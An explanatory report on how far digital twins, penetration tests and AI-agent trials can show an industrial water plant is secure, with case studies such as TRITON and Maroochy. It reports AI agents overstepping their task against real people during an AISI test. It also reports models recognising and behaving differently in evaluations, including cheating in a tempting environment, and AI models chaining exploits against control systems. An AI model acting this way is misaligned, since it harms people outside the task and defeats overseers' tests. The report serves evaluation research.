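Engineers build a staging network from an inventory, so it lacks anything the inventory missed, such as a modem that a contractor installed years ago or an old account that still works. Testers cannot use either one to attack the copy. Accounts can also differ by design, because a utility may not want production passwords in a test system. If the test accounts have narrower permissions than the real ones, an attack that depends on an over-privileged account will fail in staging even though it would succeed in the plant.

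Scanning the live network for forgotten connections is risky because unexpected traffic can trigger safety faults in a programmable logic controller (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026, *HAVE*). Builders of security twins therefore often rely on listening to existing traffic, which reveals little about unused connections.

A security twin is a map of a network's computers that gives each possible attack step a probability of success. It does not model the plant's water or pumps. Its builders often derive the probabilities from public severity scores, which rate a software flaw from 0 to 10 without regard to the computer it is on. Sammartino and Pasquini measured the success rates instead. Their HAVE system tries a harmless version of an attack on a virtual copy of the computer, records whether it works, then resets the copy and tries again.

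They applied the measurements to an invented network with two routes from the internet to an industrial operator's screen. With probabilities from the severity scores, the attacker had a 0.748 chance of getting through the first route and 0.540 through the second. The chance that at least one would work was

1 − (1 − 0.748) × (1 − 0.540) = 0.884

The last step, to the operator's screen, had a probability of 0.45, which gave a total probability of 0.398. After the measurements, the first route's probability fell to 0.013 because protections on the computers stopped the attack. The second route's probability rose to 0.951 and the last step's to 0.936, because the same protections did not affect the flaws there. The total rose to 0.891.

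So the original twin was wrong in both directions, and the errors did not cancel out. The original figure also varied more, from 0.140 to 0.647, when Sammartino and Pasquini changed the formula that converts severity scores into probabilities. The figure after measurement stayed between 0.831 and 0.935.

The 0.891 is not the risk at any real plant. HAVE measures only known flaws and techniques, so Sammartino and Pasquini call the measured success rates lower bounds. They also concede that attack times from a virtual machine do not apply to physical controllers. Their method needs a virtual machine it can reset, so it is unsuitable for embedded controllers that run directly on their own hardware. At the example plant, this excludes most of the level 1 controllers, next to the pumps.

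Operators are just as hard to copy. In a twin, the "operator" may be a script that stops the dosing pump two minutes after an alarm. Lam and colleagues mention that real people may misread a twin's output, respond too slowly or take the wrong action, especially if overloaded or poorly trained. An operator dealing with a burst main might not look at the chlorine alarm for half an hour. Operators can also do better than the script, for example by noticing a strange smell. Singh and colleagues want the records to separate what the system achieved alone from what it achieved with an operator's help. If the scripted operator rescued the example plant in 40 of the 300 scenarios, those 40 results depend on the two-minute response.

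### A claim that states its limits

Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting such results. It covers the test environment and system version, the assumptions, any interventions available during the test, the measurement method, the scenarios run, the property observed in them, and the remaining uncertainty. The results support a claim about the working plant only as far as the assumptions justify it.

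At the example plant, the claim might read as follows. Version 4 of the controller and version 2 of the agent kept outlet chlorine between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre in all 300 listed scenarios. The tests used the twin as it stood on 1 June, with the dosing interlock switched on and outlet chlorine recorded every minute. Engineers have checked the twin's chlorine model against plant data for doses between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre.

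This is more useful than "the system passed" because a reader can see that the attack that cut the dose to 0.4 milligrams lies outside the range in which anyone has checked the model. The law may also require the utility to record how its test environment differs from production.

Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions into six kinds. The failures in the last column are invented examples.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail at the example plant |
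|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The copy reproduces the physical and digital features that the claim depends on | Chlorine decays faster in the plant than in the twin |
| Coverage | The scenarios include the events and attacker positions that the claim is about | No scenario starts from the chemical supplier's connection |
| Observability | The monitors record enough to recognise a failure | Readings once a minute miss a short peak |
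| Containment | The test cannot cause harm outside its boundary | A command from the twin reaches a real pump |
| Transfer | Results from the copy carry over to the plant | Nobody has compared the two under unusual doses |
| Governance | The right people review the records and know how to use them in the decision | The board sees only the number of passes |

Containment can fail even when experienced people run the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).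 A utility that uses an AI agent as the attacker, as the PNNL researchers did in their offline exercise, should assume that the agent may try any connection it can reach.

### The weakest necessary evidence

To get from the assumptions to a verdict, Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on 15 dimensions, such as timing, network realism, plant realism and reproducibility. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong, and an unclear case counts as Absent. For a given claim, the assessor picks out the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade among them:

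strength of claim ≤ lowest grade among the necessary dimensions

Suppose the example utility has Strong evidence that it can observe and repeat its tests, Moderate evidence that the test network is realistic, and Weak evidence about how chlorine behaves at low doses. A claim that the tested attacks cannot make the real water unsafe is Weak. Running 30,000 scenarios instead of 300 would not change that grade. A study of chlorine decay at low doses could raise it to Moderate at most, because the network evidence would still be Moderate.

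Singh and colleagues work through a similar case in water treatment. SWaT is a physical testbed with real controllers and instruments. Researchers use it to evaluate attack detectors, which are programs that raise an alarm when the plant's data suggest an attack. Suppose a detector works well on SWaT, and a vendor claims it will therefore protect a particular city's water plant.

Singh and colleagues grade observability, containment and network realism as Strong because the SWaT testbed can record what happens in detail, keep the attacks contained and reproduce realistic network traffic. The grade for attack representation is Weak because the attacks on SWaT may not resemble those that the city's plant would face, where the attacker may have different access and the network a different layout. The grade for transfer from one plant to another is also Weak because the city's process is different.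 Even WADI, another water testbed, differs from SWaT in both its process and its attacks.

The claim about the city's plant is therefore Weak. To raise that grade, the vendor would have to improve both Weak grades, for instance by designing attacks around the city's own network and checking the detector on data from the city's plant. More recordings from SWaT would not help. The vendor could instead make a narrower claim, that the detector recognised the attacks in the SWaT recordings. This claim doesn't depend on the results transferring to another plant, but it still needs accurate measurements and correct labels for which periods contained an attack.

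The case illustrates the method. Singh and colleagues used their own judgment to grade a configuration they describe, and did not run a new experiment on SWaT. They also graded families of test environments against the claims people would like to make about deployment. None reached Strong for sensing, plant realism or evidence of real-world transfer.

The rule does not give a probability of safety or a minimum level of reliability. A plant with a Weak claim may be safe, and the grade means only that the evidence is not enough to show it. Strong grades on every claim would not prove safety either, because the parts might interact in a way nobody examined. It would be a mistake to convert Weak into a number, such as a 30% risk, and use it in the formulas for failure-free tests.

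The rule also depends heavily on which dimensions the assessor calls necessary. Singh and colleagues require a written reason for each choice and forbid leaving a dimension out because its grade is inconvenient, but two honest assessors could still disagree. The lowest grade alone also hides progress, because a plant with one Weak dimension gets the same verdict as a plant with ten, so Singh and colleagues keep the full list of grades next to the result. An independent interlock can change which dimensions are necessary, because a claim about the water may no longer depend on how well the learned controller reads its sensors. If the interlock uses the same sensors, the dependence remains.

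Varlamis and colleagues found no safety violations in any of their traffic-signal simulation tests, but they add that this is "not a safety certification". They also write that their simulations do not establish operational safety, legal compliance or industrial fidelity.

The industrial example from Varlamis and colleagues shows why the caution is justified. They simulated a controller keeping the water level steady in one vessel, and sent it six forged or malformed requests. The detector raised six alerts, and the level stayed at 5 metres throughout. In 100 varied runs, the average number of alerts fell to 3.88, but still no request affected the process. The simulation enforces its safety rule separately from the detector, so the lack of any effect mainly confirms that the programmers implemented the rule correctly. It does not show what would happen if a real valve stuck, and Varlamis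 and colleagues say they did not show "industrial-plant realism".

Under one of their design rules, the detector must not have access to the simulator's record of which messages are attacks or what the true water level is. This rule would help any utility with a twin. At the example plant, the twin can calculate the chlorine level at every point in the pipes, while the real controller gets readings from only a few sensors. If the engineers let the controller read the calculated values, it will perform better in the twin than it can in the plant.

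### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a pump, an AI agent may work out that it is in a test and behave differently than it would in the real plant. A twin contains many clues, such as unusually clean readings, placeholder names and unrealistically frequent emergencies.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often write that they are being evaluated, speculate about the evaluation's purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. A utility that uses such a model as its control agent therefore cannot assume that the agent will mistake the twin for the real plant.

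A model can also suspect a test without changing its behavior. Its suspicion doesn't prove that it can tell a test from real work, since it might express the same suspicion just as often during real tasks. The example plant's learned controller cannot suspect a test because it only turns sensor readings into pump speeds and doses. It may still respond differently to simulated data, but only because those data differ from the real plant's.

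The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, so a test can make an agent look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between test and real results was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly.

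*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests the opposite. It reports an experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. This result may also be compatible with the earlier finding, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was in a benchmark.

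If the example plant's agent misbehaved five times as often in the plant as in the twin, roughly the change in Fable 5.2's cheating rate, the 300 clean runs would support an upper bound of about 5% instead of 1%. If it behaved worse in the twin, the 1% bound would be too high. The utility cannot tell whether to raise or lower the bound until it compares the agent's decisions in the twin with its decisions in similar real situations. OpenAI has started tracking this difference for its own models.

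Reading the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only to a degree. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from tests of unreleased models that several properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. An agent that writes nothing about a test may still have recognised one. Buying from a different developer may not avoid the problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

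### What copies are good for

Despite these problems, a utility still needs a copy. It should not test whether an interlock stops a tenfold overdose of chlorine on the plant that is supplying the town's water. Sammartino and Pasquini go further and require their attack trials on industrial systems to run on replicas, because even a failed attack can leave a program in an unpredictable state.

Copies also let testers repeat an experiment from the same starting conditions. HAVE restores its virtual machine in about a tenth of a second before each trial, so any change in the success rate must come from the testers' changes or from chance. In a working plant, the weather, demand and operators differ from one trial to the next. Repeatability doesn't make a copy realistic, though, because a twin's errors will recur in every trial.

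The best argument for twins is that they find faults early, when repairs are cheap. Lam and colleagues describe using twins from the first design and virtual prototypes onwards. A failure in the copy is useful even if the copy is crude, because engineers can investigate whether it would also happen in the plant. Some failures will be quirks of the simulation, and investigating them takes time but harms nobody. The simulated message flood, for example, revealed that the detector detects nothing when the queue is full, and a designer could act on that without knowing how often floods occur on real roads. Relying on a test that finds no failures requires much more trust in the copy.

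Engineers can build some of this trust with paired tests. Singh and colleagues describe a robotics method in which researchers run the same tasks in simulation and in reality, then check whether the controllers rank in the same order in both. The example utility could change the real chlorine dose slightly, within safe limits, and compare the plant's response with the twin's prediction.

Safe experiments check the twin only near normal operation, while the attacks that matter push the plant far from it. For those conditions, the utility needs evidence from other sources, such as a physical testbed, a spare pump on a workbench or records of past incidents. Sometimes this evidence is easy to get. To check the decay rate at low doses, an engineer can add chlorine to a sample of the plant's own water and measure how much is left after four hours. The engineer should repeat the measurement in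 summer.

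## Can a test find an attack path that nobody knows yet?

An attack path is the chain of steps from an attacker's first foothold to a harmful effect on the process. Testers sometimes find flaws that nobody knew about, but even on a perfect copy of the plant, they can run only the attacks that they or their tools come up with. Therefore, 300 tests without a failure do not establish how many other attack paths exist. Testers can roughly estimate how many flaws they missed, and competitions with planted flaws provide measured miss rates.

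### What a catalogue leaves out

Many testers take their scenarios from a catalogue of known techniques. A widely used one for industrial systems is ATT&CK for ICS, in which MITRE, a US non-profit, lists what attackers have done in real incidents. This is a sensible place to start because attackers reuse what works, but a technique enters the catalogue only after somebody has observed it.

The entries are also broad. One covers attacks through a flaw in a device that faces the internet. To try it, the testers need a specific flaw, and they normally pick one that is already public. If the plant has installed the patch, the attempt fails and the testers tick the entry. The tick provides almost no evidence about whether the plant could withstand an attack through the next flaw to be discovered.

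A path can be unknown because it depends on an undiscovered flaw in a component, such as a firewall or a controller's firmware. If attackers exploit the flaw before the vendor has a fix, it is a zero-day. Finding such a flaw usually means taking a single product apart for weeks, and a two-week test of a whole plant rarely leaves time for that.

A path can also be unknown even when every weakness in it is known. If the example plant has 40 known minor weaknesses, an attacker can arrange four of them in order in about 2.2 million ways. Nearly all of these chains achieve nothing, but nobody can check them all by hand, and 300 scenarios cover very few. Severity scores don't help much, because they rate each weakness alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw an AI model chain low-severity flaws into serious attacks.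 Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, gives an industrial example from the laboratory test that Townsend also reported. A model found that one gateway had open, authenticated connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could reach all fourteen. Such connections can be normal, so an engineer who checked the devices one at a time might see nothing wrong.

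The third possibility is a failure of the AI model that nobody has seen. A learned controller can order an unsafe dose for some combination of readings even if its code has no faults. If it takes ten readings and each has 100 possible levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Testers therefore use search programs that change the inputs step by step to make the output worse. If the search finds nothing, the controller may be sound or the search may be weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defeated 12 published defences for language models by adapting its attacks to each one. It got past most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most had let almost nothing through when their developers tested them.

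Small changes in how people set up a model can also change its behavior. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a general OpenAI model refused an attack task that a version tuned for security work carried out. The example utility's agent could pass every test under one set of instructions and fail under instructions an engineer wrote a month later.

### Why the count of zero-days is a minimum

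Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the count includes only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. It therefore omits flaws that attackers used without anyone noticing, as well as flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and any plant may contain either kind.

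The gaps are probably largest in equipment that matters to industrial plants. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as the routers and security appliances at the border of a network. They consider this an underestimate because most of these devices cannot run intrusion-detection software. Utilities often use such devices to separate their control systems from their office networks.

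The rise from 78 to 90 is also hard to interpret, because attackers may have exploited more flaws or investigators may have caught more of them. The count can also fall without attacks becoming rarer. Zero-days in web browsers dropped to less than 10% of the total, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to better-protected browsers and partly to attackers who have become harder to observe.

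Attackers exploited an unpublished flaw in Oracle's business software as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, and investigators found suspicious activity going back to 10 July. A company that tested the software in July against every published flaw would not have found this one.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers. These are separate computers that shut the process down if, say, the pressure gets too high, and they are meant to work even when the ordinary control system has failed. The security company FireEye, which helped investigate, named the malicious software TRITON. It was the first publicly known attack on controllers of this kind.

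The attackers reached an engineering computer that could program the safety controllers and used it to try to install their own code. In August, some of the controllers detected an inconsistency between their redundant processors and shut the plant down, as their designers intended. Investigators then found the attack. The plant had also shut down unexpectedly in June, which engineers had attributed to an equipment fault.

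The path combined an unknown flaw with known weaknesses. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, later confirmed that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the firmware. The attackers also needed a network connection from the rest of the plant to the safety system, and they needed the controllers to accept new programs. Each controller has a physical key switch that blocks new programs in the "run" position and allows them in the "program" position, and somebody had left the switch on "program".

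A test drawn from a catalogue in 2016 could not have included the firmware flaw. It could have covered the key switch, but only if the testers looked at the real one. In a digital twin, the engineers would probably have set the switch to "run", following the manual. The simulated controller would then have rejected the attackers' code, and the testers would have recorded a pass. An employee with a checklist would have found the real switch in the wrong position within ten minutes in the control room.

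The attack was discovered because the attackers' code failed the controllers' internal checks. If it had passed, the plant could have run for months with safety controllers that might not act in an emergency, and nobody would have counted the firmware flaw that year.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Testers can learn something about how many flaws remain undiscovered. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the more fish the lake is likely to hold.

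Suppose the example utility hires two teams, which test the same system without talking to each other. The first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, of which 4 are on both lists. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it finds a third of all flaws, its 10 finds are a third of the total:

total ≈ (12 × 10)/4 = 30

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the overlap is small. With 6 shared flaws, the estimated total would be 20, and with 2 it would be 60.

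With a single team, the utility can use the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed for codebreaking in the Second World War. It gives the chance that the next test will show a type of failure that no earlier test has shown:

chance of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once)/(number of tests)

None of the example plant's 300 scenarios produced unsafe water, but the testers will have recorded lesser failures, such as an alarm that failed to sound or a login that the system should have refused. If 6 types of failure each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next test produces a new type is 6/300, or 2%. In another 50 tests, the utility should expect about one new type.

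If we compare any one of the 300 tests with the other 299, its failure is new only if that type appeared in none of them, which is true of 6 of the 300 tests. The formula doesn't work when the tests find no failures, because it then gives a chance of zero. The 3/n bound works better for unsafe water, where the plant has a clean record.

Both estimates will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the system contains 60 flaws, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 14 flaws, and they share about 8.6, nearly all of them easy. This overlap makes the teams look more thorough than they are, so the formula gives a total of about 23 instead of 60.

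If both teams use the same scanner and it cannot read the controllers' protocol, flaws in that protocol cannot appear on either list, so the calculation leaves them out. The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness, since a failure that the tests cannot trigger will not appear even once.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team looks mostly at the network and the other mostly at the controllers, because they will find few of the same flaws. It also happens if the teams describe the same flaw in different words and nobody notices. Neither method measures severity. The 12 unseen flaws might all be trivial, or one of them might let an attacker stop the dosing pump.

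### What skilled testers missed

Researchers need to know how many flaws there are to measure a miss rate directly, so they plant them. The largest trial of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, automated systems from seven teams had about 143 hours to search open-source software of the kind that critical infrastructure uses. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers had planted 63 flaws, of which the seven systems together found 54 (86%) and missed nine. Some press reports still give 77%, from an earlier count of 70 planted flaws that DARPA has corrected.

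A utility normally hires one team, though, not seven. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, reports finding 43 of the 63, more than any other team. The best single system therefore missed 20, or 32%.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the teams' code and logs to find out why their systems missed flaws. Many misses had ordinary causes. One program's compiled files needed about a terabyte, which probably crashed some of the systems. In another program, a flaw appeared only on the second run, so systems that checked each finding with a single run rejected a correct one.

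The teams missed other flaws because of habits they shared. Their systems recognised duplicate finds by their crash traces, but programs that hang leave nearly identical traces, so the systems treated different flaws as one. A shallow flaw could also stop a program repeatedly before the search reached deeper ones, and no team tried repairing the shallow flaw first. Seven independent teams had these blind spots in common, and that is about as much diversity as any buyer could hope for.

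The miss rate for unknown flaws may be higher than these figures, because planted flaws are often easier to find. The organisers modelled most of them on past flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard automated search without language models under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. Booz Allen saw a much larger gap between planted and real flaws when it tested 18 AI models as attackers. Models of every origin scored near the maximum on a planted flaw in a small program, but nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One of the nine examined the right component and analysed it correctly, but then dismissed it as safe.

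The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that the paragraph of the report giving the second result also credits Anthropic's best models with spotting the real flaw. It suggests reading the zeros as scores, not as a record of every attempt. There was also only one real flaw, which might have been unusually hard.

The competition showed that tests can find unknown flaws, because the teams also found 18 real ones that nobody had planted. But nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained, so the miss rate for those can't be calculated.

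### Ten professionals on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals to attack a live university network of about 8,000 computers. Each person worked for up to ten hours. The researchers also ran several AI agents on the same task, including their own agent, ARTEMIS.

The ten testers found 49 different valid flaws. Individual totals ranged from 3 to 13, so even the two best testers each found only about a quarter of the flaws, and the average tester found 14%. Most testers found the same two flaws, but nearly all the other flaws appeared on only one or two testers' lists. Every tester found at least one critical flaw, so any of them could have submitted an alarming report that left out most of what the group found.

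The Good-Turing idea gives a sense of how much more there was to find. The ten testers made 69 valid finds. More than half of the testers found each of the two common flaws, so those two account for at least 12 finds, leaving at most 57 for the other 47 flaws. At least 37 flaws must therefore have been found by only one tester. Those single finds make up more than half of the 69, so the next valid find by a similar tester would probably have been new. This estimate is approximate because one person's finds are not independent draws.

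ARTEMIS came second overall, and 9 of the 11 flaws it reported were valid. The people and the software missed different things. Eight of the ten people found a serious weakness in some remotely controlled Windows machines, but ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical screens and reported minor problems there instead. Six people found a flaw in a newer management server, but the people gave up on an older server of the same type because modern browsers would not open it. ARTEMIS got into the older server because it worked without a browser.

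Testers missed some flaws for reasons that had little to do with skill. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each one at least once. One of the best human testers noted a vulnerable server early on and never went back to it.

A longer test would probably do better, since ten hours is short and most commercial tests last one or two weeks. On the other hand, the university's staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. The network was also an office-type network with no physical process. A small plant has far fewer computers than a university, so a team could cover it more completely. Still, the result is a good reason for the example utility to hire testers who work in different ways, such as a human team and an AI agent. Together they will find more, and the overlap between their lists will give a better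 estimate of what both missed.

### Faster discovery in 2026

AI models have become much better at attacking systems since those two trials. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make a system do something it shouldn't. In exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed an attack on a simulated network called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that attack.

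The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI looked at published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than better searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

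The industrial tests gave similar results to the tests on exploitation. Pogorelec reports that in Booz Allen's laboratory, one model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had only the network's address ranges and no engineering documents. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but more slowly. Some defences worked, although the models often found another route. A controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start.

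In a separate test by the security company Frenos, three of ten models produced a workable plan for an industrial attack in about 90% of attempts. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the models received information about their targets in advance. The models also had to write only plans, so the 90% is not a rate of successful attacks.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. It published its ranking of AI attackers together with Guile, a product for disrupting such attacks, and its press release presents the two as parts of one approach. That interest is no reason to dismiss the laboratory findings, which agree with government evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, for example, found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. Claims such as a 95% reduction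 in attackers' success call for caution, because The Next Web traces that figure to Booz Allen's tests of its own methods.

For a utility, the main effect is that a passed test goes out of date sooner. Suppose that in 2025 researchers published two flaws that would each open a new path into the example plant. If that rate held, there would be a 50% chance of another appearing within about four months of the test (ln(2)/2 years). If the rate rose to 3.6 times that, as it did for the 21 organisations in May, the time would fall to five weeks.

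Attackers also improve. Claude Opus 5 took first place in Booz Allen's updated ranking on 28 October 2026, less than two months after the first edition, and set a new high for finding flaws in real software. A utility whose testers had used the best model in September could no longer say they had tried the strongest attacker available.

The newly published flaws were already in the plant on the day of the test. Attackers learn from publication where to look, but the vendor also learns what to repair, and defenders can search with the same models. Palo Alto Networks reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The curl result is also encouraging, because it suggests that repeated searching can exhaust the flaws that current tools can find, but few industrial controllers have had nearly as much scrutiny.

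Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it, because plants often wait for a planned shutdown before they install a patch. The patch can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two AI repair tools write patches for the competition's flaws, then asked experts to review the patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. So after a repair, testers need to try variations on the attack as well as the original.

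### Starting from an assumed breach

Many security professionals would reply that a utility does not need to find the unknown flaw. In an assumed-breach exercise, the testers start inside the network, so it does not matter whether a real attacker would have got in through a zero-day, a stolen laptop or a careless contractor.

This is a good reply for the first step. In Booz Allen's tests on an office-type network, Claude Mythos gained full administrator control in every attempt when it started with a stolen employee password. The owner of such a network would learn that one stolen password could give an attacker full control, and could act on this without finding any new flaws.

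But the rest of the path can also contain unknown steps. In the Saudi case, an exercise that started on the engineering computer would have shown that the computer could reach the safety controllers. If the testers had worked on the real equipment, they might also have noticed the key switch. They would not have known about the firmware flaw, so they could easily have concluded that an attacker would get no further.

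The utility could assume that more components fail as well, but the number of cases grows quickly. With 20 components there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If the utility assumes that everything has failed, the exercise has no defences left to test. Somebody therefore has to choose which failures to assume, and will tend to choose the ones that people already worry about.

The approach works best for the AI model. Testers can replace the chlorine controller with a program that orders the worst dose it can, instead of searching 10²⁰ combinations of readings for one that makes the controller order a dangerous dose. Suppose a mechanical limit on the dosing pump keeps the dose between 1 and 5 milligrams per litre, and the water takes four hours to reach the outlet. At the earlier decay rates of 0.1 per hour in winter and 0.2 in summer, the chlorine at the outlet stays between 0.45 and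 3.4 milligrams per litre whatever the controller orders. This is within the safe range of 0.2 to 4, so a single calculation covers every failure of the dosing model, known or unknown. Engineers use the same kind of reasoning when they design a plant by starting from the consequences.

However, the calculation holds only if its assumptions are true. The example plant's controller also sets the pump speeds. If it slowed the flow until the water took twelve hours to reach the outlet, a dose of 1 milligram per litre in summer would leave only 0.09 milligrams per litre, which is unsafe. The mechanical limit on the dose would not prevent this even if it worked perfectly, so the plant would also need a limit on the flow.

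## What can a test say about people and AI agents who are allowed to act?

The mechanical limit on the dosing pump works no matter who orders the dose. This is useful because some harmful orders come from people who are authorized to give them. An operator at the example plant is allowed to lower the chlorine target, and that may be the right decision when the incoming water is unusually clean. On another day, the same operator could enter the same number to harm the town. The control system would receive identical commands from an authorized person and carry out both.

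An adversarial test looks for ways to make a system do something the attacker has no permission to do. A tester who borrows a water plant operator's login and lowers a target setting has shown only that operators are allowed to change it, which no vendor can patch. The test is still useful if it measures how much each role's commands can affect the water, because the utility can then decide whether the role needs that much authority. It cannot measure how likely anyone is to misuse that authority.

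### Four people with the same login

An authorised insider is a person or software agent that has valid permission to act on the system. Security staff often use "insider" more loosely, for anyone who gets in with a working password.

| Who acts | Has permission? | Wants to do harm? | What a test before launch can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | Yes | Yes | How much damage the role's commands can do |
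| Mistaken insider | Yes | No | Whether the system catches the slips that testers think of |
| Former employee whose access survived | No, although the login works | Often | Whether shared or forgotten logins exist on the day of the test |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | No | Yes | What the login opens, and whether a further check stops it |

The controller cannot distinguish these people by their commands, but the utility has to, because the remedies differ. Closing accounts promptly stops former employees but not current ones. Requiring a physical token at login may stop an outsider with a stolen password, but not a malicious operator, who already has a token. The law can make the same distinction. For example, the EU's AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which does not describe an operator on shift.

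### Three convictions

The oldest of the three cases happened in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, where the contractor Hunter Watertech had installed radio-controlled equipment at 142 sewage pumping stations. Vitek Boden supervised the work on site until he resigned in December 1999, and the council then rejected his job application. Early in 2000, pumps stopped when they should have run and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* uses court papers to recount how Boden drove around the district at least 46 times and sent commands to the stations with stolen equipment. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks and rivers.

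At first, engineers blamed the installation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) notes that reinstalling the system did not help, and that the engineers could see little of what was happening because the system kept no logs. They added a logging program in February. On 16 March, after nearly two months of faults, they confirmed that a person was causing them. Knowing this did not prevent the large spill ten days later.

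Boden had never worked for the council, and his right to use the contractor's equipment ended when he resigned. He fits best among the former employees who still had access, although he kept knowledge and hardware instead of a password. Because he stole the hardware, he also resembles the outsider with stolen credentials. A test before launch that started with one of the contractor's units would have shown that the stations accepted its commands and that nobody could later trace who had sent them. It would not have shown that Boden, the site supervisor, was going to exploit this, and he was the obvious person to ask for help with the test. The example plant's testers would have missed an attacker in a similar position because they left the chemical supplier's connection out of scope.

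Even after the arrest, it was hard to establish which commands Boden had sent. He argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have produced some of the messages. A jury convicted him on 30 counts, and he received two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss write that his appeal was rejected, but according to Queensland Judgments, an online library of court decisions, the appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 and left the sentence in place.

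In the American water-plant case, Wyatt Travnichek worked for the Post Rock Rural Water District in Kansas from January 2018 until he resigned a year later. His duties included monitoring the plant after hours through a remote login. *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, 2021) reports that somebody used that login on 27 March 2019 to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters, and that investigators traced the intrusion to Travnichek's phone. He said he had been drunk and remembered nothing. He pleaded guilty to tampering with a public water system and to reckless damage to a protected computer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Kansas Water Utility Insider Cyber Attack 2019* (2022) adds that staff shared the login and nobody had changed it after he left. The utility said the attack did not affect customers' drinking water.

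Travnichek still had access after he left his job. A test while he was employed would have found nothing wrong with that access, because he was entitled to it. The test could have found the shared login, and a good tester would have asked what happens to such a login when somebody leaves. That depends on what the staff do on the day, which may be years after the test.

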